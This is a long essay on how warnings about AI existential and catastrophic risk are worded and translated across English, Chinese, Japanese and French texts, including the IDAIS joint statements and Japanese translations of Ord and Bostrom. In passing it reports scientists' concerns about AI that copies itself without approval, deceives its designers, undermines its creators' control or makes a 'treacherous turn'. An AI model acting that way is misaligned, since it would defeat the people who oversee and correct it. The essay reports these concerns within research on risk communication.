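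A week later I-AIIG published Xue's exchange with Sanders as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In it Xue repeatedly mentions “AI risks” but never calls them existential. He discusses why international efforts are fragmented, how China regulates in small steps, and where the two countries could work together on safety standards. His strongest language is about a world in which a few countries and companies own the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing, which he told Sanders “is frightening”. Zeng went further in the remark that MIRI quotes, saying that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing “catastrophic risk to humans”.

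Sanders did not use “existential” in the published questions either, so Xue was not avoiding a word that the chairman kept using. The word came from the title of the event, and the institute repeated it in its headline. The headline describes the panel's subject fairly, but the transcript is better evidence of how Xue himself describes the danger, and there he presents it as a problem of governance.

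## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists in two languages

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists from China, the West and elsewhere discuss the most serious dangers of advanced AI and sign a joint statement. Bengio and Yao started the meetings in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

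The organisers publish these statements in English and Chinese. Unlike Yao's warning of June 2025, they let anyone lay one version beside the other.

### “May” and “will” in the Oxford statement

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), contains the full joint statement in both languages. In the English version, the signatories warn that AI may soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and may escape human control. They conclude that AI “may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades”.

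The Chinese has 人工智能将对全人类构成生存性风险. Piece by piece, AI (人工智能) will (将) pose (构成) a survival-type risk (生存性风险) to all humanity (对全人类).

The Chinese sentence uses 将 and drops the "may". Chinese verbs have no tenses, and 将 is a formal adverb that places an event in the future, as in a notice that a meeting will take place in June. It doesn't always express as much confidence as the English "will", but a sentence with 将 and without 可能 ("may") presents the event as settled. Using 可能 instead of 将 would have kept the doubt.

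Nobody has publicly explained the change. Tsinghua AIR, the Institute for AI Industry Research that Zhang founded, published the same Chinese text and labels the English version the original, so the "may" probably came first and disappeared in translation. The translator kept such words elsewhere in the paragraph. The English uses "may" or "could" in three other places, about helping terrorists, escaping control and damaging institutions, and the Chinese has 可能 each time. The most likely explanation is that the phrase "in the coming decades" led the translator to add the future marker 将, which lets the sentence read smoothly without 可能. A Chinese editor might also have found "may pose a risk" repetitive, since a risk is already a possibility. Both explanations are guesses, and a deliberate decision to strengthen the warning would have produced the same text.

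Writers in English make the same change. One English news report, published just before the summit, said the scientists had warned that advanced AI “will” pose an “existential risk to humanity”, and the journalist presumably had the English statement.

The Chinese sentence is stronger because it says that AI “will pose” a risk, where the English says “may pose”. It doesn't predict that humanity will die out, since 风险 (“risk”) leaves that open. 全人类 (“all humanity”) adds a little more force and makes clear whose survival 生存性 refers to. But the Chinese leaves out outcomes that people survive, which the English covers.

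Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi all signed. They work at Chinese institutions and could have compared the versions, but the list of signatories doesn't show whether they did.

### The other words of the Oxford statement

The statement opens with “unacceptable risks to humanity” in English and 不可容忍的风险 (“risks that cannot be tolerated”) in Chinese. 容忍 means to put up with something, often somebody's bad behaviour, so 不可容忍 conveys some moral anger. The plainer equivalent is 不可接受 (“cannot be accepted”). The dialogues' own website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, quotes the same sentence in both languages, but its Chinese version uses the milder 不可接受, and has 人类 (“humanity”) where the full statement has 全人类 (“all humanity”).

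“Disempower” also became milder in Chinese. The signatories warn that even AI systems that do what their designers want could “destabilize or disempower existing institutions”. The Chinese version translates “disempower” as 削弱, “weaken”, but a weakened institution still has some power. “Institutions” became 社会机制, “social mechanisms”, which is less likely to bring courts and parliaments to mind. “Destabilize” became harsher, since 破坏 can mean anything from “disrupt” to “wreck”, so the warning is about equally alarming overall. But the Chinese version no longer describes a world whose institutions have no power left. Such a world is close to the part of Bostrom's definition in which humanity survives without its potential, whereas a world with weaker institutions could recover.

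The demands on companies are firmer in Chinese. In English, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators that their systems will not cross certain red lines, while in Chinese they "must" (必须) do so to win the regulators' approval. The Chinese translation of the 2024 *Science* article is weaker than the English, replacing a demand for licences with one for "management". Both translations have links to Tsinghua, but they do not lean consistently towards caution.

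### Severity words from Beijing to London

At the second dialogue, in March 2024, the scientists proposed a list of things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving its designers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with the warning that unsafe AI “may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes”. The phrase “or even” reflects the common view that existential risk is the worse kind of catastrophe. Toby Ord signed the statement.

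The Chinese quotation that the organisers chose for their website comes from another passage, on how scientists and governments helped to avert “thermonuclear catastrophe” in the Cold War. It uses 灾难 for “catastrophe”, both for nuclear war and for what AI might bring, and 可能 to convey the uncertainty of “could arise”. 灾难 is also the everyday word for a flood or an air crash, so it sounds less extreme than “catastrophe”, although “thermonuclear” makes the scale clear in the Cold War example.

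In Venice that September, the scientists discussed AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the official Chinese translation of their statement, followed by the English. The central warning concerns “catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity”. The Chinese, 可能给全人类带来灾难性后果, matches the English closely and keeps its “could” (可能).

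The translation describes the same harm but is looser around that phrase. The English warning is about loss of control or malicious use of "these AI systems", meaning the superhuman ones. The Chinese warning is about "AI systems", which includes the chatbots of 2024, and lists misuse before loss of control. The Chinese version also makes superhuman systems sound somewhat less likely and further off. In the English version, experts agree that such systems are "likely" to arrive in the coming decades, and many expect them "imminently". In the Chinese, experts agree that they 可能会 ("may") arrive in that time, and many expect them 更快 ("sooner").

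The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people who build them. In the English quotation on the organisers' website, some systems already show the “capability and propensity” to undermine their creators' control. The Chinese quotation gives the aim of ensuring 对齐 (“alignment”) and human control of advanced AI, to safeguard human wellbeing. It is not a translation of the English one, which is much more alarming. However, the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025) that the signatories had warned that AI more intelligent than humans might escape control or fall into the hands of criminals, and bring 灾难性风险 (“catastrophic risks”).

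The London statement of April 2026 is about attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, first on computer networks and later with engineered diseases. The English term for the harm is “societal-scale”. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains two Chinese equivalents, 全社会 (“the whole of society”) in the official translation and 大范围危害 (“wide-ranging harm”) in AIR's headline. The headline is weaker, because a power cut across several provinces is wide-ranging but doesn't harm the whole of society. 全社会 usually refers to one country's society, whereas the victims in the Oxford statement were 全人类 (“all humanity”).

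| Dialogue | English | Chinese | Chinese put back into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | “may pose an existential risk to humanity” | 将对全人类构成生存性风险 | will pose a survival risk to all humanity |
| Beijing, 2024 | “a catastrophe that could arise”; elsewhere “catastrophic or even existential risks” | 可能带来的灾难 (for the first phrase) | the disaster it may bring |
| Venice, 2024 | “could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity” | 可能给全人类带来灾难性后果 | may bring catastrophic consequences to all humanity |
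| Shanghai, 2025 | “escape human control” (organisers' account) | 带来灾难性风险 (环球网's summary) | bring catastrophic risks |
| London, 2026 | “societal-scale harm” | 对全社会造成危害; in the headline, 大范围危害 | harm to the whole of society; wide-ranging harm |

The London translation also changes how likely the harm sounds. Where the English has “Some damage is now likely”, the Chinese has 难以避免, “hard to avoid”, which sounds more alarming. Near the end, the Chinese sounds less alarming than the English, because “significant damage is likely in the coming year” becomes damage that AI attacks 可能, “may”, cause.

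The two versions also give different figures. The English says “trillions of dollars and millions of lives” are at stake, while the Chinese says 数千亿 (hundreds of billions) of dollars and 数千万 (tens of millions) of lives. The Chinese figure is therefore about ten times smaller for money and ten times larger for deaths. These may be translation errors, since Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), which makes mistakes by a factor of ten common. Or the translator may have worked from a different draft. A footnote defines “non-state actors” by their intent and capacity to misuse AI in the English, but by their lack of government authorisation and their motives in the Chinese, a change no translator would make by accident. The change in the number of lives is probably the largest difference in severity anywhere in these texts, and comparing only the words for risk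 would miss it.

### Why “existential” dropped out

The word "existential" appears in the English statements from Oxford and Beijing but not in those from Venice and London, whose Chinese translations also have no equivalent. Translation can't be the reason, because the Venice and London statements were originally in English and the Oxford translator had already used 生存性 for "existential".

The subject of the London statement explains its wording well. The signatories feared that hackers would shut down hospitals and power grids, which gave them no reason to discuss the end of humanity, and they mentioned loss of control over AI only as one of the broader risks ahead. The subject doesn't explain the wording of the Venice statement, which was about superhuman AI escaping control and where the possible victims were all of humanity, as they had been at Oxford. The Shanghai statement returned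 to loss of control, so if “catastrophic” was its strongest word too, that would be further evidence against this explanation. But 环球网 was summarising the statement and could easily have left out a stronger word.

The scientists' requests may better explain the wording of the Venice statement. They wanted each country to have an authority that could respond to catastrophic risks, and those authorities to agree on a global contingency plan. Governments can plan for a catastrophe because somebody will be left to carry out the plan, but nobody would be left after extinction, so the word would have been out of place in a request for emergency procedures.

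Diplomacy may also have shaped the wording. By Venice the signatories included more people from outside scientific research, among them Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Each additional signatory might object to a word. Chinese officials also have their own vocabulary. In a call that MIRI quotes, Xi Jinping asked in July 2026 for measures against loss of control and for “early warning and emergency response systems”. The Venice scientists had asked for much the same two years earlier. Their wording may have made the proposals easier for Chinese officials to adopt, or it may simply be the usual way to describe a plan for emergencies.

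The statement that uses "existential" most plainly came out of Beijing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, its signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who never used the word in the published exchange with Sanders two years later. On the second day the group met senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, reports that they discussed "existential risks from artificial intelligence" and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The word did not prevent the meeting, but the organisers had every reason to describe it as a success, and the officials may have supported the red lines without accepting the term "existential".

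Speakers in China could still use strong language about AI after that. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the Shanghai dialogue ended the day before Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in the same city. Geoffrey Hinton told the conference that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), written at Tsinghua, describes scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely, and warns that the apparent agreement hides a paradox. Unlike a speech, a joint statement has to satisfy everyone who signs it.

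The scientists had not changed their minds either. The *Science* article that warned of extinction appeared two months after the Beijing statement and four months before the Venice one. Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) names Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Xue among the article's authors, and all five signed the Venice statement.

The simplest remaining possibility is that the people involved changed. Two signatories closely associated with existential risk, Ord at Beijing and the physicist Max Tegmark at Oxford, are not listed for Venice on the organisers' website. If either had proposed the word, his absence would be enough to explain why it disappeared, but the signatures don't show who drafted what.

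If an early Venice draft included "existential" and someone removed it, the comments would probably show whether a diplomat objected to it or an editor wanted consistent terms. If no draft included the word, the statement's purpose or the choice of participants would better explain its absence. Until a participant publishes the drafts or describes the sessions, the best explanations are the purpose of the Venice statement and the subject of the London statement. Diplomacy is a plausible but unproved explanation.

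### What readers saw in each language

Most people who heard of these statements read a headline or a summary. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese announcement of the Oxford statement quoted the sentence about intolerable risks at the top and mentioned survival risk only in the third paragraph of the statement. CHAI's English release also quoted the “unacceptable risks” sentence first and used “existential” only in the full text. Both institutions were quoting the statement's opening line, so the order does not show that the Chinese institute buried the stronger phrase.

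In English-language coverage, by contrast, Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, which reposts the start of a *Financial Times* report on the Beijing meeting, calls the statement a “stark warning” and quotes “catastrophic or even existential” in its first lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also quotes that phrase, and describes the nuclear conflict in the scientists' comparison as “world-ending”, which is stronger than their own “thermonuclear catastrophe”.

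In 2025, 环球网 looked back on the Beijing statement and described it differently, saying the scientists had wanted the industry to put a 紧箍咒 on AI to prevent its misuse. The 紧箍咒 is the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a gold band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. Because the Monkey King is powerful and wilful, the image suits the red lines against AI that seeks power or deceives its makers. But preventing misuse covers only the red lines on weapons and perhaps cyberattacks. The summary conveys that the scientists wanted strict control but leaves out their fear for humanity.

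The apparent difference between Chinese and English reporting may reflect timing and length, since 环球网 wrote one sentence over a year later, while the English reports were news stories from the week itself. For the Venice statement, by contrast, AIR gave Chinese readers a stronger summary than English readers. In the organisers' Chinese notice, which AIR reposted, the scientists call for joint action on the 灾难性风险 (“catastrophic risks”) that AI may bring. In the English notice, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), they call for action on “AI risks”, and the word “catastrophic” doesn't appear.

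The English press restored the emphasis on severe risk. Futurism based its headline on the “catastrophic outcomes” sentence, though its writer complained that the signatories were vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. Nathan Gardels's article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, began with Russell and Einstein's 1955 manifesto and the “existential danger” of nuclear weapons. A reader could easily think that the Venice scientists had used the word “existential” themselves.

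The signatories of the London statement wrote that attackers with minimal capacity “will gain access” to some state-level hacking tools within the next year. The official Chinese translation keeps the “will” with 将, but the summary in AIR's introduction above it uses the weaker 有望. The expression literally means “there is hope”, and Chinese newspapers generally use it for good news, such as a drug that should soon reach patients.

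## Japanese words for existential risk

Chinese translators have mostly settled on 生存风险, "survival risk". 生存 (*seizon*) also means "survival" in Japanese, but Japanese writers use several terms for existential risk, and none is clearly dominant. The closest match to the English, 実存的リスク, is also the most likely to make readers think of existentialist philosophy. Japanese philosophers coined 実存 in the 1920s to translate a German term, so it never had the older, plainer meaning that "existential" has in English.

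### The rival terms

存亡 (*sonbō*) joins 存, to last or remain, with 亡, to perish. It is a literary word for the question of whether something will survive, and Japanese speakers use it of countries, companies and local railway lines. 存亡の危機, “a crisis of survival or ruin”, is a stock phrase. 存亡リスク adds リスク (*risuku*), borrowed from the English “risk”. Readers take 存亡 as a single idea, much as English speakers take “life-or-death”, so the compound doesn't suggest a risk of surviving. It is at least as severe as “existential risk” and more vivid, since one of its characters means to perish. Like the Chinese term, it doesn't specify whose survival is at stake unless the writer adds 人類 (*jinrui*, “humankind”).

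実存的リスク uses 実存 (*jitsuzon*), the word for "existence" in existentialist philosophy. The adjective 実存的 also appears in 実存的危機, the kind of existential crisis in which a person wonders what life is for.

存在リスク uses 存在 (*sonzai*), the everyday word for existence or presence. The matching Chinese phrase, 存在风险, can be read as the sentence “there are risks”. The Japanese compound can't be misread this way, because the sentence would need a particle and a verb ending, but it is still obscure and could suggest a risk that comes from something's presence. SEOFAI's glossary entry *existential risk* uses 存在リスク and defines it well, as a threat that may end human civilisation or permanently limit its potential. But the entry's Japanese sentences repeatedly switch into English, so a machine probably wrote them, and the entry is weak evidence of what human translators prefer.

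滅亡 (*metsubō*) is the word for the fall of a state or a great family, such as the Roman Empire or the Heike clan, and 人類滅亡, "the ruin of humankind", refers openly to the end of humanity. Many Japanese readers will also know the phrase from popular prophecy. Gotō Ben's 1973 bestseller about Nostradamus persuaded a good part of a generation that the end might come in July 1999, so 人類滅亡 in a headline about AI could plausibly remind older readers of that failed prediction.

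絶滅 (*zetsumetsu*) has the same two characters as the Chinese 灭绝, in reverse order. Biologists use it for extinction, and the term for an endangered species is 絶滅危惧種, "species in fear of extinction". It sounds more sober than 滅亡, although Japanese historians also use it in their term for the Nazi extermination camps, 絶滅収容所.

| Japanese | Romanised | Literal meaning | What an ordinary reader is likely to understand | Any room for outcomes with survivors? |
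|---|---|---|---|---|
| 存亡リスク | *sonbō risuku* | survive-or-perish risk | Something may not survive, perhaps a country or a firm | A little |
| 実存的リスク | *jitsuzonteki risuku* | risk to *jitsuzon* | A philosophical danger to how a person lives | Yes, but readers won't think of tyranny |
| 存在リスク | *sonzai risuku* | existence risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| 人類滅亡 | *jinrui metsubō* | ruin of humankind | Everyone dies | Hardly any |
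| 人類絶滅 | *jinrui zetsumetsu* | extinction of humankind | Everyone dies | None |

The last two columns are judgements based on everyday usage. The adjective “existential” leads translators to 実存. A translator who started from the noun “existence” would probably never choose it. Kotobank's entry for *existence*, from an English–Japanese dictionary of usage, lists 生存 (“survival”), 存在 (“existence”), 存続 (*sonzoku*, “continued existence”) and 実在 (“real existence”), but not 実存. Its example about the “continued existence of industry in Japan” becomes a Japanese sentence about industry surviving.

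### Where 実存 came from

Japanese philosophers have given Heidegger's *Being and Time* unusual attention. Okada Yuta's *翻訳への途上*, a study of how they translated its main terms, counts eleven Japanese versions, including revisions and one still in progress, against two in English and two in French. The terms were difficult to translate because German has three words, *Sein*, *Dasein* and *Existenz*, that a Japanese writer might be tempted to translate as “existence”.

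Nishitani Keiji ran into the problem in 1927 while translating Schelling's essay on human freedom. After the war he recalled struggling to keep the three apart and finally coining 実存 for *Existenz*. The first character, 実, means real or actual. Kuki Shūzō, who had returned to Japan after spending most of the 1920s in Europe, was using the word by 1929, and Okada thinks he may very well have borrowed it from Nishitani. Kuki's 1933 essay on Heidegger became the basis of the vocabulary that Japanese translators still use.

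Other philosophers proposed 生存, 存在 and 自覚存在 (“self-aware existence”), which its supporters shortened to 覚存. The first published Japanese translation of *Being and Time*, from 1939 and 1940, used 生存 for *Dasein* and 覚存 for *Existenz*. The philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō preferred 存在 for *Existenz* because he thought 実存 hid the term's long history in European thought.

Three of the words in this dispute, 実存, 存在 and 生存, are also the main candidates for translating "existential" in existential risk, so Kuki's reasons for choosing between them are useful here. He rejected 自覚存在 because it would remind readers of Fichte and Hegel. He rejected 生存 because it tended to suggest biological and physiological existence, whereas Heidegger meant a human being's way of being. Okada agrees, and adds that 生存 would draw too much attention to Heidegger's remarks on death. A warning that AI may kill everyone should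 make readers think of biological existence, so Kuki's argument against using 生存 in philosophy is an argument for using it in such a warning.

Kuki's own account of 実存 also shows why the word makes a risk sound personal. Uehara Mayuko's essay on his philosophy, *「名」と「実存」*, explains it through Kuki's example of a gramophone needle. Anyone who needs a needle of a certain make and number can use any needle of that kind. The sixteenth-century ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi, by contrast, had no finished essence that somebody else could have fitted just as well, because his life made him who he was, moment by moment. 実存 is the actual existence of such an individual, who knowingly chooses how to exist. For Kuki this meant agonising at every moment over how to live and how to die, and he contrasted it with "mere life" at the biological level.

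In Kuki's sense, 実存 belongs to one person at a time, and it is hard to see how a species could have it. 実存的リスク suggests a danger to somebody's way of living, such as that of a translator who sees no point in the work now that a machine does it. This is close to the danger Eisikovits described in English when he argued that AI threatens people's judgement and not their survival. Few Japanese readers know Kuki, but a dictionary would give them much the same idea. The online dictionary diqt's entry *実存* (2026) defines the word as a human being's subjective, concrete existence, especially the way an individual actually lives in the world.

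The Japanese name for existentialism, 実存主義, strengthens the association between 実存 and the philosophy. The Chinese name is 存在主义. Weblio's *Existentialism*, which reproduces the Japanese Wikipedia article, mentions 存在主義 as an alternative but objects that it doesn't distinguish actual from universal existence. A translator who wants to avoid suggesting existentialism therefore has to be careful with 実存 in Japanese and 存在 in Chinese.

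People who already know the English term can use 実存的リスク without confusion. A page of personal notes on the site Scrapbox, *実存的リスク*, describes it as a term from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The page covers both parts of Bostrom's definition, listing human extinction and the destruction of life's long-term potential, along with pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear war and artificial general intelligence.

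### 存亡リスク in the Japanese translation of *The Precipice*

A Japanese translation of the second chapter of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses 存亡リスク throughout. The translators made it for a Japanese course on effective altruism, with Ord's permission. Ord defines his terms in this chapter, so the translation also explains what 存亡リスク means.

The chapter first puts 存亡リスク in quotation marks, as a concept that needs explaining, and Ord asks how it relates to more familiar ideas such as the extinction of a species or the collapse of civilisation. He then presents two futures that humanity survives. In one, civilisation collapses worldwide and the environment is so badly damaged that the survivors can never rebuild. In the other, a world tyranny like the one in Bostrom's scenarios never falls. The translation describes such a tyranny as 人類絶滅とほぼ同意義, “almost synonymous with human extinction”.

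The definitions come only after this, with the English terms in brackets. They use Ord's wording, defining a 存亡的破局 (“existential catastrophe”) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and a 存亡リスク as a risk that threatens to destroy it. The phrase for “threatens to” is 恐れのある, which Japanese forecasters use when a storm or tsunami may come, so the definition doesn't overstate or understate how likely the harm is.

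The Japanese definition still includes outcomes short of extinction, but the term 存亡的破局 suggests extinction because 亡 means to perish. Readers later learn that humanity does not always die out after a 存亡的破局, which is Ord's point but sounds strange in Japanese. The English term "existential catastrophe" does not have this problem because it is vague enough to mean whatever its author decides.

In one place the translation narrows existential catastrophe to a failure to survive. Ord writes that a true existential catastrophe would be the decisive moment of human history, “the point where we failed”. In the Japanese, humanity fails 自らの存続に, “at its own continued existence”. The added words exclude one of the chapter's own examples, a world tyranny that never ends, because humanity would have failed in Ord's sense but would still exist.

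Two other words change the tone. 可能性 (*kanōsei*), the translation of “potential”, is also the ordinary word for “possibility”. It works well when Ord compares humanity to a child, because Japanese parents and teachers often speak of a child's 可能性. But the same chapter has 人類滅亡の可能性, “the possibility of human extinction”, so one word refers both to what Ord wants to protect and to the chance of losing it. Readers can tell the two meanings apart from context, with a little more effort than in English. 破局, the word for “catastrophe”, sounds grave when volcanologists use it for the largest eruptions, but in celebrity news it means that a couple has split up.

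English “extinction” is also translated as 絶滅, 滅亡 or 全滅 (*zenmetsu*, “total annihilation”). The variety does little harm, and in one case it helps. Ord repeats the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. 全滅 makes the difference clear because it contains 全, “all”.

Ord also insists that the term applies only to humanity as a whole. He mentions that people speak of existential threats to a country, and thinks many of those claims are exaggerated. The restriction matters more in Japanese than in English because 存亡 is an old word for the fate of states, and on its own it may well make a reader think of a state first. In the chapter's discussion of AI, the translators wrote 人類存亡リスク, adding 人類 (“humankind”), which makes it clear that the risk is to humanity.

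### The Japanese *Superintelligence*

The Japanese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* replaces the English subtitle, “Paths, Dangers, Strategies”, with 超絶AIと人類の命運 (“transcendent AI and the fate of humankind”). 命運 is the kind of fate that can run out, so the subtitle makes clear that humanity itself is at stake. An online glossary of the edition's vocabulary, *Japanese translation of AI safety terms*, has thirty entries but none for existential risk, so it doesn't show which Japanese term the book uses. Readers can't infer the term from the other entries either, because the translator had no single method.

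- “Mindcrime”, Bostrom's word for harm to minds simulated inside a computer, is simply spelled out in Japanese sounds, マインド・クライム.
- “Treacherous turn”, the moment when an AI that has behaved well while it was weak stops doing so, becomes 面従腹背, an idiom for people who obey to your face and defy you in private. It is wonderfully clear about the deceit, but it loses the turn.
- “Failure mode” becomes 不具合モード. 不具合 is what a carmaker calls a fault in a recall notice, and Bostrom's failures include an AI that wipes out humanity. Japanese engineers have a firmer term, 故障モード (“breakdown mode”).
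- “Differential technological development”, the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, becomes 技術開発の差別的進展. In ordinary Japanese 差別的 means “discriminatory”, as in racial discrimination.

A translator who made the last kind of error could have written 実存的リスク. Each part of the term is a respectable dictionary equivalent, but the whole makes a Japanese reader think of something else. The same translator could have written 存亡 by taking the approach that led to 面従腹背.

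### The state's own survival: 存立危機事態

Since late 2025 the most prominent Japanese phrase about a threat to survival has been used about Taiwan, not AI. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could become a 存立危機事態 (*sonritsu kiki jitai*), a situation in which Japan may use force to defend another country. The Chinese government reacted furiously. The phrase was still in the news a year later, when an editorial in *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, was headlined 首相が撤回するしか道はない ("The prime minister has no choice but to withdraw it"). The Taiwanese site Newtalk's *高市「台灣有事」答詢周年* (2026) cites a report in the business newspaper *Nikkei* that trade between Japan and China had cooled along with their political relations.

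In 存立, 立 means “to stand”. The word applies to things that people set up, such as a state or an institution, and would sound wrong for a species of bird. 危機 means “crisis” and 事態 means “situation”. Under the law, a 存立危機事態 exists when an attack on a foreign country that has a close relationship with Japan threatens Japan's own 存立 and creates a clear danger of overturning, from the foundations, the people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The government's Japanese Law Translation site translates the term as “survival-threatening situation”.

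Journalists writing in English have been less consistent. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Not to Alter Official Position on “Existential Crisis”* (2025) uses both “existential crisis situation” and “a situation that threatens Japan's existence”, while *Japan PM says survival threat triggering joint defense unlikely beyond US*, from Hong Kong's The Standard, keeps the official wording. English readers may therefore see “existential” in stories about Taiwan as well as in stories about AI.

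Japanese has separate terms for meanings that English covers with the single adjective "existential". A person's existential crisis is 実存的危機, a company's is 存亡の危機, and the state's, in law, is 存立危機事態. All three can be translated back into English as "existential crisis", which would hide the difference.

The legal phrase is also much milder than Bostrom's term. It concerns one country, which may well recover. The government has never listed the cases that qualify. In a cabinet statement reported by Jiji Press, it said it would judge each situation objectively on all the available information. *Behind the Latest Japan-China Blowup (Part 1)*, a Nippon.com analysis, traces the concept to the need to keep the alliance with the United States working, and notes that the 2015 legislation deliberately left open which countries count as close. Abe Shinzō, then prime minister, defended the legislation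 with the example of a closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's crude oil passes. Iran in effect closed the strait in 2026 (Adnkronos, *Japan Marks 10 Years since Landmark Security Legislation Took Effect*, 2026). Losing that oil could do Japan terrible damage, but it would not wipe out the Japanese people, let alone humankind.

The wording of Takaichi's phrase, 存立危機事態, links existential risk to the state only weakly in Japanese, since 存立 is not a usual translation of "existential" in writing about AI. The word 存亡 makes a stronger link. Newtalk's *高市「台灣有事」發言滿周年* (2026) gives the phrase to its Chinese-speaking readers as 存亡危機事態, which is harsher and within one word of 存亡リスク. If a Taiwanese editor found 存立 and 存亡 so close, some Japanese readers might too, and a headline with 存亡リスク and no 人類 could then make them think of war over Taiwan. Nobody seems to have tested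 this.

### What officials, researchers and journalists write about AI

Japan's AI law, which the Diet passed in May 2025 to promote research and use, contains nothing like the language of the security law. Its examples of danger are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, all of them threats to 国民生活の平穏, the “peace and quiet of the people's lives”. The law doesn't mention existential risk, so officials who draft from it have no reason to choose between 実存的 and 存亡.

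The evidence for researchers and newspapers is patchier, and there does not seem to be a count of how often either group used each term in 2025 or 2026. The Japanese texts on existential risk rely on English originals. The *Precipice* chapter, the Scrapbox notes and SEOFAI's glossary each explain the English term, but each uses a different Japanese one. Researchers who read Ord's chapter in Japanese will probably write 存亡リスク, and those who work from the English adjective will probably write 実存的リスク. Journalists can drop the technical term and write 人類滅亡 or 絶滅, which are clearer but leave out the outcomes that people survive.

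## French words for existential risk

French translators have an easier start than Japanese ones, because French already has an adjective, *existentiel*, that looks like the English *existential* and has the same two main senses. *Risque existentiel* is the obvious calque of Bostrom's term, but it has the same ambiguity. French writers can also use *risque d'extinction* (“extinction risk”), *risque de catastrophe planétaire* (“risk of worldwide catastrophe”) or *risque majeur* (“major risk”).

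### The four terms

In everyday French, *existentiel* often follows *crise*, *angoisse* or *question* and refers to the meaning of a person's life. People also use *question existentielle* jokingly for trivial choices, such as which of two desserts to order. After *menace* (“threat”), the adjective refers to survival, usually a country's, as “existential threat” does in English reports on wars. *Risque* is not usually paired with *existentiel* in either sense, so readers have to work out the meaning of *risque existentiel* from context.

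"Threat" is probably the safer noun for a campaigner. In a social media post collected by Obsant (2026), the writer recommends Maxime Fournes, president of the French campaign group Pause IA, and mentions that he too speaks of a *menace existentielle*. The writer doesn't explain the phrase, and admits to panicking at people who insist that AI carries no risk.

The calque *risque existentiel* may sound odder to philosophers than to other readers. French translators of Heidegger use *existentiel* for the choices a person faces in living their life, and *existential* for the structure of human existence in general. In their usage, a *risque existentiel* concerns one person's life, much as 実存 makes the Japanese calque sound personal.

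The calque *risque existentiel* can cover all of Bostrom's definition. Daniel (2017), in *Pourquoi les risques S sont les pires risques existentiels*, the French version of an English talk, repeats that definition in full and presents extinction as one main example. The talk is about *risques S*, risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, in which the victims go on living but would be better off if they didn't. *Risque existentiel* sounds natural for such a future, whereas the Chinese 生存风险 ("survival risk") would sound wrong. The translator also renders "X-risks" as *risques X*, which won't help a newcomer, because in French a *film X* is pornographic and a *plainte contre X* is a complaint against persons unknown.

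Biologists use *extinction* for the death of every member of a species. The word also means putting out a fire or switching off the lights. French speakers usually describe an endangered species as *en voie de disparition* ("on the way to disappearing"), so *risque d'extinction* sounds a little more scientific than "extinction risk" does in English. It is still the plainest of the four terms.

*Catastrophe* is a looser word. A French cook may exclaim it over a burnt tart, and *la cata* is slang for a mess. Barthélémy (2016), in *Petite liste des catastrophes auxquelles vous avez pour le moment échappé*, recalled that when he ran the environment section of *Le Monde*, an editor once mockingly asked him which catastrophe he was going to announce this time. The adjective *planétaire* therefore has to show the scale of the harm. Translators use it for “global” because the French *global* often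 means “overall”. *Planétaire* can simply mean “worldwide”, as in *succès planétaire* (“worldwide hit”), but readers who know the phrase *limites planétaires* (“planetary boundaries”) may think of the environment first.

Betga (2020), in *Les menaces majeures contre l'humanité en 2020*, summarises a report on global catastrophic risks for the African think tank CEIDES. The subtitle uses *risques catastrophiques globaux* for these risks, and the first sentence uses *risques de catastrophe planétaire*. The first sentence also describes them as threats to the survival of humanity, which is far more severe than the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the population.

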